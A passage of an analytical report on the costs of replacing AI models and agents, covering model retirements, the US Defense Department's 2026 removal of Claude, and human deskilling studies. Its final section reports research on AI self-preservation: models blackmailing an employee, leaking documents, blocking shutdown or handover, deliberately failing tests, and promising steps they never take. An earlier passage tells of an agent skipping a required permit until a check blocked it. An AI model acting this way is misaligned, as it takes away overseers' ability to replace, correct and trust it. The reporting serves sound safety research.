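Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied what happens when a supplier withdraws a model that other software depends on. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved software off models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and matched 5,139 of them to official retirements. Among moves off models that had been retired by the time of the study, an estimated 82 percent came after the shutdown date. Reviewers judged that 40 percent of these late changes were repairs to products in use.

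People acted earlier when they had longer notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and 89 percent of the changes were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing its Assistants API, a service for building agents, and only 13 percent were late. The Assistants API also took more work to replace, which may have encouraged people to plan.

The size of the change depended on how closely the software was tied to the model. The median number of added lines of code was 6 for software that only sent prompts, 63 for agents with tools, and 693 for software built on a specially trained version of the old model. These counts exclude the time spent checking the new model's work, but few developers seem to have checked much, since only 4.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned any evaluation. About 8 percent of the changes involved software that had failed silently, including a program for identifying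 breeds that had been answering "Golden Retriever" every time.

Kim also found 85 projects that went through at least two model retirements. They were late for 73 percent of first retirements and 73 percent of later ones, although at the later ones they made the repair sooner after the shutdown. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate improvement, but replacing a model once evidently did not make most developers prepare for the next time. The data leave out projects that nobody ever repaired, so the true late rate may be higher.

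Deliberate preparation may work better. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the company Tursio took a couple of months to adapt its prompts to a new model the first time, but cut this to a couple of weeks with a set of tests and a written procedure.

In *The Tribe Has to Outlive the Model*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes swapping agents while building an app. He went through five configurations in three weeks, sometimes by choice and sometimes because his credits ran out. For part of that time, every code change had to include a permit stating its scope and risk, and a proof recording its test results. An automatic check blocked any change that lacked them.

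All the agents had the same written instructions, including a sentence in bold that the permit was not optional. An agent running on OpenAI's Codex 5.3 supplied the feature, permit and proof together. On a similar task, an agent running on Composer 2 supplied only the feature, and added the rest after the check blocked it. One Composer 2 change took 23 submissions, only one of which was the feature. Meiklejohn admits that without the check he would have accepted the incomplete version. If he had seen only the Codex 5.3 agent's work, he might have thought the check unnecessary, because that agent passed on its first attempt. He later removed the check because its last hundred runs had found nothing that his ordinary tests would have missed.

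Meiklejohn concludes that whatever has to survive a change of agent must be stored with the project. His examples are rules he wrote after accidents. One forbids database triggers (actions that run automatically when data changes) because they once put false dates on users' posts while he was trying to repair something else. A new agent could not learn this from the code. He reports that the rules have outlasted every model since.

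This is one developer's experience with similar tasks, and it supports enforced rules more strongly than written ones. Composer 2 had the bold sentence but complied only when the check stopped it. Meiklejohn has argued that written rules usually fail to change what an agent does, and he wants them placed where the next model can't skip them. The invoice agent's firm could write down that payments to one supplier need a second approval, but it would be safer to have the payment system refuse them without one.

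### Why these tests don't measure entrenchment

Most of these experiments test how a newly started agent recovers from a brief fault within the same task. They measure robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when something goes wrong. Measuring entrenchment requires replacing agents that have been in the job for different lengths of time.

An agent can tolerate faults well and still be hard to replace. The invoice agent might retry every failed connection and pass all 65 AgentChaos tests, while its notes hold the only explanation of how 40 suppliers bill for freight. An agent that crashes every week could be easy to replace if it keeps everything in the purchasing database.

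Li, Jiang and colleagues come nearest to varying how long the incumbent had been working, because they switched models at different points in a task. When GLM-5.3 took over from the small Qwen model with a log file, it solved 63 percent of the programming tasks if the switch came 30 percent of the way through, and 53 percent if it came at 75 percent. The later switch gave a worse result, probably because there was more weak work to repair, since nobody had come to depend on the small model.

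The experiments also leave out the people around the agent. A four-minute run is too short for a clerk to forget how to match invoices or for a supplier to get used to the way the agent settles disputes. Kim's software was in real use, but the data cover only dates and lines of code, not the work that organizations lost. The longest-used model that Meiklejohn mentions had been his main one for two months, and he didn't measure what he lost by replacing it. None of these researchers repeated the same replacement in the same organization after, say, one month, six months and a year.

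## The US Defense Department's replacement of Claude in 2026

The US Defense Department ordered a move away from Anthropic's model Claude in February 2026 and had switched to other companies' models by early October. Its staff had worked with Claude for more than a year before the order and had built software and habits around it, which laboratory tests leave out. There is no public sign that the department had ever practiced working without Claude.

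The dispute was about how the military could use Claude. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate AI surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over the department. He designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of defense contracts, and Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September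 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could make military operations fail. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

### How the department's leaders noticed the dependence

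Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, led its negotiations with Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes how Michael became worried about relying on Claude. After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, Anthropic asked the data company Palantir whether the forces had used Claude. Anthropic considers the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if Claude stopped working, or refused a request, during the next operation. He went to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized that they were "potentially so dependent on a software provider without another alternative."

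The Defense Department could have learned earlier, from a list of approved models, that it had no alternative to Claude in the military's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that Claude was the only model available in those systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available only in unclassified ones. Checking the list would have taken almost no effort, but it wouldn't have shown how much work a replacement would take. The department would have needed a drill to find that out, and it had no approved successor to run one with.

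The department also had reason to know that an AI supplier might leave. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Google, an early partner in the project that produced Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then took over. The military relied heavily on Claude in Maven, a platform for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets that every regional command was using by March 2026.

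At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department could choose from many other suppliers. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, under which the government could have compelled Anthropic to keep supplying Claude without the restrictions. The threat suggests that he was less sure of the alternatives than he claimed, although it may have been only a bargaining tactic.

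### Three deadlines

Published accounts date the designation from February 27 to March 5 because it happened in stages. Hegseth announced it on February 27, the day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The official letters are dated March 3, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The department notified Anthropic on March 4, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and some news reports give March 5 as the date of the formal designation.

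The deadline for removing Claude also moved, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows:

| Order | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, February 27 | 6 months | August 27 |
| First memo to the department, March 6 | 180 days | September 2 |
| Second memo to the department, April 2 | 180 days | September 29 |

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed both memos. They were almost identical, except that the second no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

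In mid-March the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On May 1 the department signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their models on its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

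On October 5 the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to a summary of the BBC's story by the South Korean journalist 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the department had planned to finish by the end of August but took about two months longer because so many systems contained Claude. "Two months" must be a loose figure, since October 5 is only five weeks after the end of August. The department finished at most six days after the April memo's deadline of September 29. The change took no more than 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, or a little over seven months.

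### The model was the easy part

Most of the difficulty in replacing Claude lay in getting permission and in repairing what people had built around it. The model itself is probably simple to replace, since a program can send its requests to a different model after a small change. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones."

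The department has to certify software before it can run on a classified network. One contractor said that recertifying systems that ran on Claude could take months, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification takes 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. They may have been describing different jobs, since changing the model inside a system is less work than replacing the whole system. The longer estimate is believable because the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects, although that process covered the company and not just one piece of software. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former Pentagon official, says that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months."

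Certification is part of the handover work, *H*, and must be finished before the successor can start, but an organization can do it in advance. A firm with an invoice agent could put a second agent through its security review and arrange its payment permissions while the first is still working well. A drill would show whether those preparations were complete.

Maven also contained prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of Reuters' sources said that Palantir would have to choose another model and rebuild parts of the software. When the department tested rival models, they responded differently to the same prompts, and varying the prompts from model to model produced better results.

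Some staff had built agents to search through vast amounts of data, and developers were frustrated that they would lose them. But the military did not typically use Claude as an agent in classified systems. Kahn compares its typical use there to a chatbot that sits on top of existing software and has no connection to weapons. Its main task was to sort and summarize intelligence reports, according to a source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. A tool that summarizes reports is probably easier to replace than an agent that has been paying suppliers and keeping private notes for a year, so the department's seven months may be a poor guide to how long it takes to replace such an agent.

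The users had also learned which of Claude's answers needed checking. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, in the early stages. Users can write down what they know about one model's errors, but most of it loses its value when that model is replaced.

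A count of finished work would not show this loss, because the new model might summarize as many reports per hour as Claude did while its readers missed more errors. So a drill should check a sample of the successor's work for errors that the regular reviewers missed.

### Finding out where Claude was

Military contractors had to remove Claude from their defense work, but many may not have known which of their programs depended on it, because software companies often build on one another's products. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic (Alper, 2026, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*).

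The Air Force Research Laboratory, which pays companies to develop military technology, asked its contractors to report every use of Claude by August 1 and remove it by September 1. It sent this notice on July 9, when 98 of the 180 days in the April memo had passed, though some contractors had heard earlier. The Air Force's own order had come out only on May 21 and was less than a page long. Passing the order down from one office to the next took much of the time.

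A temporary block like the one Google puts on its test servers every quarter might have found some of these dependencies faster than a questionnaire. It would find programs that send requests to Claude while they run, but not code that Claude wrote months earlier and that runs without it. That code keeps working after Claude is gone, so it matters for complying with a ban but much less for replacement cost.

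### Back to Excel, and waiting for a settlement

One official told Reuters that staff who had used Claude to search large datasets were in some cases doing it by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. They could evidently still do the work, though more slowly. After years of relying on AI, staff might lose that ability.

A Pentagon technologist said that other staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. These workflows were making Claude harder to replace even after the department had ordered its removal. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to commit to a rival model or to make the change easy to reverse.

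Because of these delays, the work did not necessarily require seven months. Some offices may have needed all of that time, while others waited for most of it and then moved quickly.

A substitution drill would make waiting more tempting, because everyone would know that the regular agent was coming back. In a two-week drill at the manufacturer, the purchasing department might set aside its most awkward invoices until then, which would make the substitute look better than it was. To correct for this, the firm would need to count the postponed invoices and attribute the delay to the drill.

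Davies allowed units to request exemptions, but only for critical work "where no viable alternative exists." Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests." The number of exemptions Davies granted would be a good indication of how much work only Claude could do, but it doesn't appear to be public.

Davies also told officials to prioritize removing Claude from systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. Starting with those systems makes sense if the product is a security threat. A drill should instead start where mistakes do little harm, as Netflix does when it limits an experiment to a small share of its users.

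### Testing the successors after the ban

The department began testing rival models at the start of March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. According to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), the department recruited 25 people from five regional commands who were "power users", meaning they already used its AI tools heavily. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. A senior official said that some had expected to prefer Claude, but that they resisted the alternatives less than the department had feared. The official would not release any measurements.

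The testing was closer to a product trial than a substitution drill. It could show which model experienced users liked, and the department learned from it to adapt its prompts. But the testers worked outside Maven, so they would not have discovered which of Maven's workflows failed without Claude. Their mild reaction is still somewhat reassuring, because Kahn expected the change to be hardest on power users, who had built the most customized workflows and knew Claude's faults best.

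If the department had run the same trial in 2025, it could have learned about the prompts while it faced no deadline or war. It could also have learned how long it takes to certify a second model, which was probably the most useful thing to know in advance.

### What people predicted and what happened

Most of the forecasts date from the first weeks of the change. Fortune (2026) cited a Defense One report that removing Claude could take months. MeriTalk reported that Michael expected minimal disruption because the department was already adopting other models.

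| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hegseth: a handover within 6 months | A little over 7 months at most |
| Saunders: 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Maven moved within about 5 months, if Michael is right |
| Michael: minimal disruption | Some manual work and delay, but no published measurements |
| Michael, in September: finished by the end of the month | The BBC reported on October 5 that use had ended |

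The figure for Maven is inferred from Michael's statement on September 10 that all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago", which probably means early July at the latest. If so, the change was much faster than Saunders expected. The department may have hurried the reviews because of the ban, or found that a new model inside an existing system needed less scrutiny than a new system. It may also have accepted more risk. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, though the answer matters to anyone planning a replacement.

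Michael's "90%" is also hard to interpret, because he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. If the last tenth consisted of the hardest systems, it could have taken much more than a tenth of the work.

Michael said that the transition had "been great." He said military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But he had led the failed negotiations and had good reason to describe the result as a success. An IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently, which could easily be true even if Grok was faster. Those who preferred Claude may not have been neutral either. The contractor said the department's career IT staff hated the ban because they had finally made military users comfortable with AI.

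The comparison with ChatGPT also does not separate the effect of changing suppliers from general progress in AI. Models improved quickly during 2026, so users who moved from an older Claude to a newer ChatGPT would probably have noticed an improvement whichever company had made the new model. The department would have had to compare models of about the same age on the same tasks to tell the two effects apart.

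One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the department's portal for unclassified work, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison isn't evidence that the successors are worse than Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that two of the portal's models had arrived only on August 31. How an organization installs a successor can evidently matter more than which one it chooses.

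### Several models instead of one

Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, he said, the military would have been stuck with inferior technology. In March he said "I need redundancy" to explain why he wanted several suppliers on the same terms.

Having several approved models removes the long wait for certification, but it doesn't guarantee that work can move between them. Michael also said that the new models have "different attributes depending on the mission", so staff may use ChatGPT for one kind of work and Grok for another. If they write prompts and build workflows for each model and learn its typical errors, the department could end up with several models that are all hard to replace. It could test this by occasionally swapping ChatGPT's and Grok's work for long enough to see what fails.

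### The missing cost figure

The department has not said publicly how much the replacement cost. Accounts of the case cite several large sums, but none of them is the department's cost of replacing Claude. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. Palantir's contracts related to Maven have a potential value of more than $1 billion. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

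The department's cost of replacing Claude would include Palantir's rebuilding work, security reviews, the hours staff spent rewriting prompts, and the analysis that was late or wrong in the meantime. Saunders called the change costly and "a loss of productivity", but he sells services to the military and gave no figure.

Even a complete figure would come from a fairly gentle replacement. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the ban, while it prepared the successors. Before the ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also offered to help remove the model if the department wanted a different supplier. The change was therefore more like the maternity leaves at BancoEstado than the sudden illnesses, and it provides little evidence about the sudden failure that Michael had feared in January.

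The department may already have some of the data needed to estimate the lost output. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day with the help of AI. Daily counts of reports summarized or targets reviewed, together with error rates, would show whether work slowed or got worse as each command changed models. The commands that changed first could be compared with those that changed later, unless the later ones delayed because their work was harder to move.

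## When AI is withdrawn and people take over: a ban, outages and colonoscopy

Some Pentagon staff went back to searching data by hand when they lost Claude, but the department has published nothing about how well they did it. Researchers have better measurements from programmers, stock traders and doctors who had to work without AI. People who lose AI may do worse because they lack a convenient tool, or because their own skills have declined. They notice the missing tool within hours. Skills fade over months, and the loss may show only in the quality of unaided work, so a firm that takes the AI away for a few days and counts finished tasks can easily overlook it.

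### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when it was blocked, so it is unlikely that many people had forgotten how to work without it.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among developers in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, about half the average of 2.4%, on the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days, their release rate did not clearly differ from that in the other two countries.

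Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, jumped on the Monday and then declined. Use of a harder-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, rose by about 9 percent that week. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that developers had probably lost time getting around the block and then gone back to using ChatGPT.

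Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and developers who listed no organization were unaffected, so it would be wrong to say that Italian programmers' output halved. A year later the two economists replaced the paper with a larger study of more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It found no significant overall effect on output in the first four working days, although Italian users resolved fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two working days. Perhaps ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they were slow to recognize, or had been distracting them.

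Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion about the same ban. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4 percent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 percent, and less experienced developers lost the most productivity. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect, because software takes weeks to design, write and test. The two teams also measured output differently, so the length of the study may not fully explain why their results differ. Still, an Italian firm that judged the ban after two days might have decided that its junior programmers were better off without ChatGPT, and changed its mind by the end of the month.

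The ban was also incomplete. Other AI tools, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available, and anyone with a VPN could keep using ChatGPT, much as John Rusnak kept trading through his vacations. Bonabi and colleagues report checks suggesting that workarounds made little difference to their results, but Kreitmeir and Raschky think their own results understate the effect of a complete loss of access.

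Investors expected much more damage than either team found. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did about 9 percent worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. Share prices reflect expected profits over many years, so this figure is a poor measure of work lost in April.

### Outages and a four-day experiment

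A service outage is in some ways a better test than a ban, because it comes without warning and users can't get around it with a VPN. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. During eight major outages between February and August 2023, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 percent below average, according to SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research. LeCompte (2026), in *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, describes a March 2026 paper that uses outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to study how share prices respond to news.

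The fall in trading is good evidence that investors were using ChatGPT, but weak evidence on whether they could have managed without it, because an investor who expects the service back by the afternoon can wait.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea, six of them students, to stop using the models for four working days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over. Others lowered their standards, like the computer science student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take, and one worked overtime as a result. Several asked other people for help, which they had been avoiding for fear of being a nuisance, and two found it more useful than the AI.

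Some participants thought they had lost the ability to do the work, or had never acquired it. One junior programmer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug." Oh and colleagues warn against treating these difficulties as lost skill. They think the participants had arranged their work around instant help and hadn't had time to rearrange it. The study can't show whether skills declined, because nobody tested the participants' unaided work or had a record of it from before they started using AI.

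### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

One student in the diary study said she would have refused to take part in a week when she had a programming assignment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, met the same reluctance on a larger scale. In early 2025 it had found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. It began a second trial that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each planned task, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

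By February 2026 METR (2026) considered the results unreliable. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they were withholding some tasks from the study. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

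Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. With AI, eight of them take 9 hours each and two take 1 hour each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 74, or by 26 percent. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the study, the researchers see a drop from 80 hours to 72, or only 10 percent.

In METR's raw figures, AI saved ten developers from the first trial 18 percent of their time and the new recruits 4 percent, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR believes the true saving was probably larger. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the refusals.

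People who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to do so. One developer compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which is unpleasant but usually possible. Still, if pay and other conditions stayed the same, a growing number of refusals to work without AI would be an easily measured early sign of dependence. If the manufacturer asks its clerks to process some invoices without the AI agent, it should pick those invoices at random, because clerks who choose for themselves will probably leave out the ones they most need help with.

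### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

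| Examinations without AI | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the clinics had AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5 points) is about a fifth of the original rate. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

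However, there are good reasons to doubt that the doctors had lost skill. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which hardly changed the result, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

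The results *with* AI increase this doubt. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. If doctors had only become worse at working alone, we would expect the software to make up for it. Perhaps the patients were different, the doctors had become less watchful whether the software was on or off, or the difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent was due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't fall.

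Three months also seems a short time to forget a skill practiced for decades, especially as the doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may instead shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues described the study as a way of generating hypotheses.

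### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that was closer to a drill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more.

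| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was withdrawn, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting point, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the less experienced doctors' patients. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

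Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss may disappear once AI is fully withdrawn. This would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill, but the Norwegian results could have other explanations. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the software, so they had little reason to depend on it. The margin of error for their results also includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

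So it is unclear whether AI made any of these doctors less skilled. The two studies are still a useful model for a firm, because they compared the quality of unaided work with a record from before AI was introduced.

### Why a second AI agent can't reveal lost human skill

Suppose the manufacturer puts a second AI agent in the invoice job for two weeks every quarter, and the changeover goes more smoothly each time. The measured replacement cost falls, but this is only the cost of switching to another agent. The clerks match no invoices during the drills or between them, so the drills don't test whether they still can. The cost of handing the job to them can rise while the measured cost falls.

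The clerks' skill matters even if the firm never plans to return to manual work, because somebody has to notice when an agent is wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues draw a parallel with aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. But practice may not be enough. The Polish doctors had plenty of it and their detection rate still fell, though the cause is uncertain.

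The firm could give clerks a random share of ordinary invoices to process without the agent, plant known errors among them, and count how many the clerks catch. An announced test would be less useful because people concentrate when they know they are being tested, which would hide lapses of attention. The firm would need about 200 planted errors before the agent arrives and another 200 later to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent of errors caught. The first day's results would show how much skill the clerks had lost, and by the second week the firm could see how quickly they were regaining it.

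A firm that has already used its agent for a year can't recover the missing baseline. It can test the clerks now and watch for further decline, but it may mistake their already reduced skill for the normal standard.

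## How AI agents react to replacement, and how independent a successor is

Rotating people exposes problems in two ways. The incumbent may admit them before the successor arrives, as the Argentine loan officers did to protect their careers, and the successor may notice what the incumbent missed or hid. An AI agent might resist replacement instead of admitting problems, and its successor might miss the same ones.

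### Models that learn of their replacement

The best-known evidence that AI agents resist replacement comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). In a fictional company, an AI model read emails showing that the company planned to replace it and that an employee was having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the employee. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful actions, and that a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough, leading models to leak confidential documents. Rules in the models' instructions reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

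Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the employee in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it said it was in a test. Tests may therefore make models look safer than they are. But the grouping depends on what the model said in each run, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Many researchers think such scenarios are too contrived to predict much. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. One of them later studied his recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting the chimp without realizing it. The equivalent in AI research is a prompt that pushes the model toward the behavior being studied. Summerfield and colleagues criticize one experiment,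 not Anthropic's, in which the researchers told the model that nothing mattered except its goal.

Google DeepMind later found that the risk of sabotage or scheming fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, according to the Fortune journalist Kahn (2026) in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Companies hardly ever use prompts that stress it, and a firm could check its invoice agent's instructions for such wording in a few minutes.

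### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 more recent models in 142 scenarios. In each one, a simulated person gives an agent a decision to make about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own fault. The researchers define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason. They had AI judges rate the conversations and used fixed rules to check what the agent had done.

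The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs. In 70 percent of those cases, the person never got the outcome they needed. Rates ranged from 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied widely even between models from the same company. Some of the behavior was fairly harmless. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 percent, but in 43 percent of its cases it handed the decision back to the person, which many firms would prefer.

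Some comparisons within the study bear directly on substitution drills:

| Behavior | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the outcome the person needs | 24% when the agent faces permanent deletion | 12% when it faces only restriction |
| Resisting a request to uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% when the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% when it doesn't |
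| Deliberately giving wrong answers in a test | 24% when a high score leads to replacement and deletion | 5% when the score has no such consequence |

The incumbent comes back after a drill, so a firm can truthfully tell the invoice agent that nobody will delete it. This assurance might help more with some models than others, since it made a large difference to Claude Haiku 5.5 and almost none to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The clinic's notes also suggest copying the agent's memory somewhere safe before the drill.

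The firm also shouldn't rely on the agent to carry out the handover. When the agent had to take the necessary step itself, it blocked the outcome in 82 percent of self-preservation cases. When the step would happen unless the agent interfered, it blocked the outcome in fewer than half. In 35 percent of all self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did, so somebody has to check that the incumbent's access has ended.

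Resistance was much rarer in ordinary programming work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of programming tasks and tested how seven models responded. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 percent of the time on the three sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on every set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 percent on one.

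Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest rate in SurvAIval, failed to comply with at most 1.1 percent of these requests. This is probably because SurvAIval combines several pressures and leaves the decision to the agent, whereas these requests were plain orders. A drill would be more like a plain order. However, Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only the response to a request, so an agent that stopped its operator from ever making one would get a perfect score.

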